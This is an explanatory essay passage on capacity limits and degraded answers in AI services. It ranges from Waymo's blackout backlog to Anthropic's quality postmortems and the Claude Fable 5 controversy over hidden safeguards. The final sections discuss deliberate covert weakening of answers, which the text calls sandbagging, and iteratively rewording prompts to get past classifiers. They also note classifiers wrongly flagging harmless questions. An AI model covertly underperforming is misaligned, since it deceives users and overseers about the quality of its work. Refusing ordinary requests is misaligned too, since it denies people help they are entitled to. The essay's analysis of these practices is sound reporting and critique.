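Waymo's staff can now mark an area as having a blackout to tell the cars there why the signals are dark. This reduces the number of requests, because one human judgment about the whole area replaces hundreds of similar ones at separate junctions. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and told the city that it had created a triage system for urgent problems.

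Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road. Whether it can safely drop many of them depends on how often a remote worker told a car to wait when the software was ready to go. If this happened once in 50 requests, dropping the checks is a real risk, but if it almost never happened, they added little except delay. Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include this figure, and it can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings because that total doesn't separate cars that had human help from those that didn't.

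### Who was at fault

At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and gave reasons for acting late. They said the cars had coped well in the early hours and PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations.

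Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble.

The queue example supports Koopman on the timing. If the imaginary company had waited ten minutes instead of 55 before cutting requests to 24 a minute, it would have had a backlog of 200 requests instead of 1,100, and would have cleared it in about 13 minutes instead of 69. This is a form of load shedding, which means turning some work away so that the rest gets done. But people need transport in a blackout. One resident told Fortune they had to call an Uber to the airport when the local train station was out of action. Refusing new trips while finishing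 existing ones would have been a reasonable compromise.

Koopman's distinction between management and software seems a little too neat, though. The staff were overwhelmed partly because the software sent them the same kind of question from hundreds of places, and Waymo's remedy changed both the software and the company's emergency management.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operation, including backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman both argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense especially for failures with a shared cause, because doubling a fleet doubles the number of cars that one blackout or earthquake can stop, but the streets have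 no more room for them.

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. The city disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to a company's fleet size, joint exercises with local agencies, and public data on where and for how long cars stop. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

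### What has changed since

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on the blackout:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
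- Remote workers must meet standards for licensing and training.
- The department can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

Some of this predates the blackout. The department published its first draft in 2024, and the 30-second rule comes from a state law passed that year. A quick answer also doesn't guarantee that the car will move. The fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said at the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that only its US-based Event Response Team can do so, as well as concern in Congress about remote workers in the Philippines. The DMV's summary mentions no minimum number of remote workers per car, although a shortage of those workers was the problem that mattered in December.

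Companies must also report "immobilizations" and say whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, which could reveal shared causes. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while it waits for advice, then drives away, doesn't count. Under that definition, companies could leave out more than 96 per cent of the long stops in the blackout.

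The CPUC does collect data on such stops, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. But the city can't see the details because Waymo claims they are confidential.

Single events have stopped groups of Waymos again since then. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of cars in the Presidio, a large San Francisco park, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. Neither report mentions a backlog of requests, so these events may not have involved the same shortage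 of remote help.

Waymo acted sooner in the November storm. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). With fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck, but a company can prepare this way only for events that someone forecasts, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

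The next day, Waymo filed two safety recalls. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second matters in a blackout because police officers often direct traffic at dark signals, as they did in December 2025. A car that correctly follows the four-way-stop rule can still do the wrong thing if an officer is waving the other traffic through.

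## Busy AI services: error message, smaller model or less thinking

Waymo's remote workers fell behind because cars sent requests for help faster than the workers could answer them. A company that runs a language model can similarly run short of computers. But unlike the remote workers, it can give everyone a slightly worse answer, which many users will never notice.

### Five ways to handle too many requests

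Suppose a service can answer 1,000 questions a minute and receives 1,200. It can queue the extra 200, reject them with an error message, or cap each customer's usage. It can also answer with a smaller model or give the model less time to reason.

A queue works well for a short burst. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes a server that takes a tenth of a second per request and has a queue ten times as long as the number of requests it can handle at once. When the queue is full, a new request takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. Language models are much slower, and if each answer took 20 seconds, a new user would wait 220 seconds for an answer. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue at most half as long as the number of requests in progress. That would cut the total to 30 seconds, because the server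 would immediately reject any requests that didn't fit in the shorter queue.

Long queues also fill up with requests that nobody is waiting for any more. Someone whose web search has been stuck for ten seconds has probably refreshed the page, sending a second request and making the first one pointless. Google suggests serving the newest requests first and dropping any whose deadline has passed.

Load shedding requires choosing which requests to reject. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a system in which every request carries one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server rejects the least important first. It rejects batch jobs, which can run hours later, before requests from people waiting at a screen. An AI company could use the same scheme to delay an overnight job that summarises old documents rather than turn away a user in distress.

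Caps set limits in advance. In one of Google's examples, a service has 10,000 processors, but four of the company's products have caps that add up to 13,000, because they are unlikely to reach their limits at the same moment. This is sensible unless one event makes them all busy together, as the blackout did to Waymo's cars. Google also recommends measuring computing time instead of counting requests, since some requests use far more of it than others. This matters even more for language models, where a message can be anything from "thanks" to a request for a video.

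The last two options, a smaller model and less reasoning, are degraded modes. Google's handbook generally favours such modes over errors. For example, an overloaded search engine can search part of its index instead of all of it. But the handbook says that servers should rarely run in a degraded mode and that engineers should get an alert when too many do.

### How retries turn a brief overload into a long one

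Many programs automatically resend a request that fails. If the cause was a momentary glitch, the second attempt works and the user never knows. During an overload, though, every resent request adds to the load.

In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 the second after that. At this rate, after a minute it is receiving 16,000 requests a second, although new requests are still only one per cent above capacity.

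This version ignores the work of rejecting requests, which Google warns can keep a server overloaded even after demand falls. Suppose a rejection takes a fifth as much work as an answer, and programs retry every second without limit. After 11 seconds, more than 5,000 retries are waiting. Even if new requests then drop to 9,000 a second, well below the server's normal capacity, it can't recover. It receives over 14,000 requests a second, including retries, and rejecting so many leaves it able to answer fewer than 9,000, so the number of retries keeps growing. If demand doesn't drop, after about 20 seconds the server does nothing but reject requests.

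Crashes make recovery harder still. Google describes a service that starts to crash at 11,000 requests a second. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, demand may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart without crashing again.

The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which a program waits longer after each failure (say one second, then two, then four), with some random variation so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. Google also limits retries in two ways. It allows up to three attempts per request, which keeps total traffic just below three times the normal level in the worst case. It also caps retries at 10 per cent of each program's requests, which lowers the worst case to about 1.1 times the normal level.

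Retries also multiply when one piece of software calls another. If three layers of software sit above an overloaded database and each makes four attempts, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Google therefore lets only the layer directly above the problem retry, and sends the others an error that means "overloaded; don't retry". An AI agent that decides to call a failing tool again is an extra layer, and ordinary retry limits may not count it. If the agent also made four attempts, the 64 requests would become 256.

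### Which of these a user can see

An error is annoying, but users who get one know that they have no answer and should try later. If they get a weaker answer instead, they may not realize that trying later could get them a better one.

| Response | What the user gets | What the user notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue | The normal answer, late | A wait |
| Error | No answer | An error message |
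| Usage cap | No answer until the limit resets | A message, often with a reset time |
| Smaller model | An answer that is more likely to be wrong | Possibly nothing, unless the service labels it |
| Less reasoning | An answer that may be worse on hard questions | A faster reply, which can look like an improvement |

When a service hides a switch to a smaller model, users can't choose to wait for the normal one, and Chow's rule shows why that matters. The smaller model in the earlier example was right 70 per cent of the time and had an expected score of −0.5. If the normal model is right 90 per cent of the time, its expected score is 0.5. Waiting an hour for it is better unless the delay is worse for the user than losing one point. A student with an essay due in ten minutes and a builder checking a beam size for next week would choose differently. The service can't tell which of them is asking,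 but announcing the switch lets each decide whether to wait.

Google's preference for degraded results makes more sense for search than for language models. A person who gets a less complete list of web pages can still judge the pages by reading them. A smaller language model may write as fluently as a large one, so the reader has less evidence of the answer's quality. But many requests don't need the best model. Someone who wants a politer version of an email would usually rather have a small model now than a large one in an hour.

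### GPT-5's automatic router

OpenAI made switching between models a central feature of ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 consisted of several models, some fast and cheap, others slower and better at reasoning. A program called a *router* picked one for each request (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess".

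A router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has tried to answer it. A six-word question about mixing two medicines may need more thought than a long request for a limerick. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies such systems, told Goldman that getting this right is "very nontrivial".

The router broke on launch day. In a post that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Altman did not say which model had answered in the meantime, but the remark suggests that hard questions were going to a fast one. ChatGPT kept replying and displayed no error, so users could reasonably conclude that the new model was worse than OpenAI had promised. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), a report on users' disappointment,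 quoted the same explanation.

Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users could soon find out by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. That helps people who already suspect something, but hardly anyone else will look there. OpenAI also let users choose between a fast and a thinking mode. After complaints about tight limits, it allowed up to 3,000 messages a week in the thinking mode. Beyond that limit, ChatGPT switched to a smaller thinking model.

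Altman's figures are evidence against some users' suspicion that the router existed to save money by sending expensive questions to cheap models. Soon after the launch, the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. So on average the router sent people to costlier models more often than they had chosen them before. It may still have sent some hard questions to cheaper models, and the people most likely to mind were those who had always picked the reasoning model themselves.

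On 11 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast model unless they asked for more thinking. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice", and it told the magazine WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. The extra reasoning also cost OpenAI money. These explanations are compatible, since users who prefer fast replies may leave when replies are slow.

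The router had also been sending conversations that showed signs of distress to models better suited to handling them. OpenAI justified losing that safeguard by saying that its new fast model scored better on safety tests. When OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, it kept the option of switching for safety, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

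### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do at a limit

Usage limits now cause many of the model switches subscribers are likely to see. The companies' help pages describe different arrangements, and these change often. The Gemini entry below dates from May 2026 and the other two from the autumn.

| Service | At the limit | What the user is told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | May continue with another available model; on the $200 plan, reaching the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit triggers an automatic switch to GPT-5.6 | When the limit resets, if that information is available |
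| Gemini | The user can continue in the same chat with Fast, a lighter model | A notice near the limit, and another at the limit with the reset time |
| Claude | Stops until the limit resets, or continues on paid credits if the user has enabled them | Current usage and reset times in the settings; "Now using credits" when paid use begins |

Claude's arrangement is the easiest to understand. Anthropic describes a five-hour limit and a weekly one, and its help page mentions no switch to a weaker model at either. The drawback is that users without credits have to stop work when they reach a limit.

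ChatGPT switches users to a smaller model when they reach a limit, which keeps them working but leaves more room for confusion. In June 2026, according to OpenAI, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats moved to a "mini" model until the limit reset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains these switches but does not say whether a notice appears in the chat when one happens. An earlier fallback was even harder to judge, because most users couldn't try it on familiar questions before they had to depend on it. From March 2026, paying users who ran out of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which was not available in the model menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

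Since late 2025, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has asked users who reach 90 per cent of their five-hour limit whether they want to switch to a smaller model. This is better than switching them without warning halfway through a job, because they can save the strong model for the hard part. In September 2026, OpenAI also stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers' voice conversations to a mini model at the limit.

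In a workplace, an administrator may make the choice for employees. OpenAI says it let business administrators send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller thinking model, which saved their company credits. Employees could still select the larger model manually, but only if they knew they needed to.

According to Google's help page, users can switch to Fast themselves, while ARY News' *How Google Gemini new compute limits affect heavy AI users* reports that Gemini switches them to a smaller model. When users exhaust the limit of Google's better image generator, Google automatically moves them to an older one. In its office software, however, Google warns people near their monthly limit and then stops accepting prompts.

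Users mostly experience heavy load as tighter usage limits. Google may change Gemini's limits without notice when capacity is short, and people without an expensive plan may lose access first. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust limits to manage capacity. In June, ChatGPT's limits for free users depended partly on "system conditions". Users can see a changing limit when they hit it, but planning is difficult because they can't predict today's limit from yesterday's.

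In May 2026, Google began measuring Gemini usage by computing effort instead of by number of prompts, in line with its own engineers' advice about requests that need different amounts of computing. The new measure is better for managing servers but harder for users to count. Subscribers soon complained that a handful of prompts had used up their allowance. Google responded by limiting how much any single prompt to its Pro model could consume, Quartz (2026) reports.

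Google has since cut access in two more ways. From 9 October, free users could use only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model (Mehta, 2026, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*). Google announced that change in advance. In December, subscribers to its most expensive plan reported that their limits had dropped by about 40 per cent, a change Google appears to have made quietly (McNeal, 2026, *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*). Heavy users noticed because they track their quotas, but nobody has a similar way to track the quality of answers.

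### Misrouted requests at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults that overlapped for several days.

The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle inputs of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, its software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to *load balancing*, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

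The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get repeated poor answers while another had no trouble. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

A rough calculation shows why users could notice this even though it would not show up in a company-wide average. Suppose the right server answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly and the wrong one 70 per cent. Misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. Even at the peak, the drop is 1.6 points. But a user stuck on the wrong server gets the full ten-point drop across all their messages.

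The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the model likely to produce tokens that didn't fit the context. A reply to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses tokens. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next one and picks at random from the most likely. Claude does this across many chips, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit ones. The steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which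 exposed a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and *batch sizes* (the number of requests the chips process together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Batch sizes usually depend on how busy a service is, so a bug of this kind could make quality vary with traffic even if nobody intended it. Anthropic doesn't report whether that happened here. It replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

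Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Their first reports looked like ordinary complaints, and Anthropic began a full investigation only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmark tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task well. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different types of server. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

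Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and over the following weeks extended the fix to all the platforms that offer Claude. It also developed tests that better distinguish a working server from a faulty one, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Testing on those systems seems the most important change, because a test can't catch misrouted requests if it always reaches the right server.

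### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the next decline to changes the company had made to the software around its models and servers, which were working normally this time.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

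The second change, on 26 March, was meant to let users resume an old session faster and with less computing. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made a particular edit. The service also stores a processed copy of the conversation for a while, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for each new message. That copy was gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to discard the old reasoning once at that point. A bug made the software keep discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had done things, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Each deletion also forced the service to reprocess more of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

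The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When it later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

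The third change was a two-sentence instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

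Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff could reproduce the problems. It says that specific, repeatable examples from users made the fixes possible.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will also test every change to the instructions on each model separately, and any change that might trade intelligence for something else will have a trial period and then a gradual release. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which partly made up for the usage that the bug had wasted.

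### Does less effort count as lower quality?

In its 2025 report, Anthropic said, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Less than six months later, it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

The two are compatible if read strictly. The model stayed the same, and anyone could turn the effort back up. Anthropic said it made the change because long thinking caused delays, which can happen even on an idle server. Anthropic also told users about the change, whereas in the simplest conspiracy theory the company secretly serves a worse model at busy times.

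But Anthropic also writes that more thinking generally produces better output, and its own tests had found medium effort slightly less intelligent. It judged this an acceptable tradeoff for much shorter delays on most tasks and for allowances that lasted longer. Those allowances exist to ration computing, so capacity played some part in the decision. A programmer whose code now contains a mistake has little reason to care whether the model or a setting caused it.

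Users mainly objected to the default. They wanted Claude Code to start at high effort and let them choose less for simple jobs. Anthropic first tried keeping the medium default and making the setting more obvious, with notices at startup and a control for changing it, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been satisfied, while others may have dismissed the notice in March and not connected it with a poor answer in April. The usage figures can't separate these two groups, which is a good reason not to treat an unchanged default as consent.

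OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about what people want. In January 2026 it reduced the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally reduced the Extended setting, which people choose because they want more thinking, and took 25 days to restore it. The two companies may both be right about their own users. Someone chatting about dinner wants a quick reply, while someone who leaves an agent to rewrite a program can wait ten minutes and may spend hours fixing a mistake.

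In its later report, Anthropic calls the effort cut "the wrong tradeoff" and repeats that it never intentionally degrades its models. That promise covers only the models, but the three problems of 2026 came from an effort setting, a deleted memory and a line of instructions, and the worst hour of 2025 followed a change to load balancing. A more useful commitment would cover everything that shapes the answer, and the product could show the model and effort level beside each reply. This display would not have revealed the misrouted requests, because the software had no record that anything was wrong, but it would have shown users when a limit or a new default had changed what they were getting. The broader commitment would also make deliberate hidden weakening, the issue that Claude Fable 5 raised, a clear breach of the company's word.

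## Claude Fable 5: telling users, or not, that they got a weaker answer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model available to the public, on 9 June 2026. It sometimes gave people a weaker answer than they expected because of a safety rule, rather than heavy traffic or a gap in the model's knowledge. Anthropic planned to tell users about some of these weaker answers and hide others, which made the launch an unusually direct test of whether disclosure matters.

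### One product, two policies

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because its skills in hacking and biology could help attackers. The underlying model is the same, but classifiers check every request to Fable. Anthropic's launch announcement listed three areas that would trigger them: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's outputs to train another). The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". More than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch.

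How much a user lost depended on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, reports scores of 80 per cent for Fable and 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. On the Diamond level of FrontierCode, a harder test, Fable scored 29.3 and Opus 13.4.

The system card also described a fourth restriction, which the launch announcement left out. It applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the software that trains a model across many computers. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Instead of switching to another model, Anthropic would make Fable itself less effective by altering the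 user's prompt, steering the model's activations (the technique that made models withhold replies to small talk), or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable could speed up other developers, who might then build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic wanted a limit that would also work on companies that ignore contracts, which the ban mostly would not.

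### The case for hiding a limit

A visible limit is easier to work around. Suppose a rival laboratory wants help with its training software. The laboratory knows from each notice that its last request failed, so it can change a few words and try again, and a program can repeat this thousands of times. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, points to a published method from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way, improving its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them.

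To withstand such probing, a visible classifier has to flag many harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. A hidden classifier can flag far fewer of these, because the attacker can't easily tell when it has fired.

Suppose, for illustration, that Fable completes 80 per cent of a certain kind of task at full strength and 60 per cent when limited. With a notice, an attacker can learn from a single attempt whether a particular wording gets through. Without one, the attacker has to compare success rates, and needs about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to have a good chance of telling one that triggers the limit from one that doesn't.

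Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that this was Anthropic's real reason and that the company chose secrecy to disturb as few people as possible. Mowshowitz thinks secrecy was the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers people received.

An honest user needs the same 160 attempts to detect the weakening but usually has only one task, while a well-funded laboratory can afford to run them all. A hidden limit may therefore work best against the people it wasn't aimed at. However, a commenter on the essay doubted that even a skilled adversary could easily spot the weakening without having seen the full-strength model do this kind of work.

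Another question in the essay is why, if silence is so effective, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, which seems more urgent. One good reason would be that it could harm defenders. A company that asked for a security check and received a deliberately poor one might conclude that its software was safe.

### Doubting every answer

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app and trained some of its AI components, pointed out that if Claude gives him bad advice about one of them, he can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit applied. Each calls for a different response. Ready wasn't building a frontier model, but the system card didn't clearly distinguish frontier model development from ordinary product development.

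Anthropic estimates that 0.03 per cent of traffic is limited. Suppose Fable gives a bad answer to one technical question in ten at full strength and to six in ten when limited. Across all traffic, only about one bad answer in 550 would then come from a limited request, so users who suspected that a bad answer came from a limited request would nearly always be wrong.

But the affected traffic was concentrated. If all of it came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, 30 per cent of their requests would be limited. Those limited requests would produce 72 per cent of the bad answers in those organisations. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI tend to be heavy users. Somebody like Ready doesn't know which group they belong to, and can't tell from an average over all customers.

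Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about scale. A visible switch in 0.3 per cent of requests would affect ten times as many as the hidden limit, but he argues it would do less damage than making people worry about sabotage in 3 per cent of their requests.

Secrecy also removes the usual way of correcting mistakes, because users can't report a false alarm they can't see. People complained when earlier Claude safeguards blocked harmless requests, and according to the essay, those complaints made the classifiers more precise. The hidden category could also have grown without anyone outside the company noticing. Several safety researchers who talked to the essay's author couldn't work out whether their own projects would trigger the limit, and were reluctant to use Fable at all.

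Mowshowitz offers one defence of Anthropic, that every AI company's training suppresses some kinds of answer without telling users. That's true, but training affects everyone who uses the model, so reviewers and benchmarks have a chance of finding the weakness. With a hidden classifier, the reviewer can get the full model while the developer gets a weaker one.

The policy also conflicted with Anthropic's published principles. Under Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should help as well as it can or make any shortfall clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (*sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability). Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, calls this a good rule for people too. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly ran contrary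 to this commitment. The effect on the person reading the answer is the same even if, as Anthropic could reply, the model wasn't choosing to hold back and other software was weakening it.

Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" in the model, though Anthropic found no such increase in the version it launched. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards, and its answers favoured the visible replacement but included some concerns.

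### Two days in June

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else who tried to do the same.

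Telling users that they got a weaker answer addresses only some of these criticisms. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too. Howard's complaint was about power, and disclosure doesn't resolve it, because a researcher who knows about the restriction still has to use the weaker model.

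Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It would now visibly send requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, as it did with those about hacking and biology. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said invisible safeguards had let it launch quickly with very few false alarms. It warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

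Fable's visible filters already caught many questions, including harmless ones. That same Wednesday, a writer at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and the biology classifier sent the question to Opus. By the time the article appeared, Fable was answering it normally. This doesn't prove that a complaint led to the fix, but with a notice, users at least know that their question was rerouted and can complain.

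Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote on 11 June that it did not fully restore trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy and wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.

### How Claude switches models now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the present arrangement, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In Claude's apps, it works like this:

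1. Classifiers check the request and everything else that the model reads.
2. If they flag it, the software runs the same request on a less capable model. Opus 4.8 handles requests about offensive hacking, while Opus 5 handles those about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development.
3. A notice explains that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again.

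Material that the user did not write, such as a web page or a file, can therefore trigger a switch. A user who goes back to Fable may trigger another switch if the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. The software blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request for Fable or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone halfway through a long programming job who would rather stop than let a weaker model edit the code. For a quick question, automatic switching, the default, is more convenient.

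Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own safeguards, with the same notices, labels and pause option. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that "all fallbacks are transparent". It also describes programmes that let organisations doing legitimate security or life-sciences work apply for wider access. Checking who is asking is a promising alternative to secrecy, because it can spare honest specialists the restrictions without giving attackers a hidden boundary to look for.

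This works differently for developers who connect their own programs to Claude through its API. By default, the service blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, without trying another model. The reply carries the code 200, which normally means success on the web, so a program that checks only the code could treat a refusal as an empty answer.

Developers can also set up an automatic fallback, and if Anthropic's servers perform it, the response includes a record of the switch. People who use Claude directly see Anthropic's notice, but the customer of a travel app built on Claude will learn of the switch only if the app's developer discloses it.

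Billing depends on when and why the classifiers stop a request:

| What happens | What Anthropic charges |
| --- | --- |
| A biology, distillation or frontier AI development classifier blocks the request before Fable writes anything | The blocked request |
| Another classifier, such as the one for hacking, blocks it before Fable writes anything | Nothing |
| A classifier stops Fable partway through its reply | The input and whatever Fable had written |
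| Opus then answers | The Opus reply at Opus rates, less a credit for having to process the conversation again |

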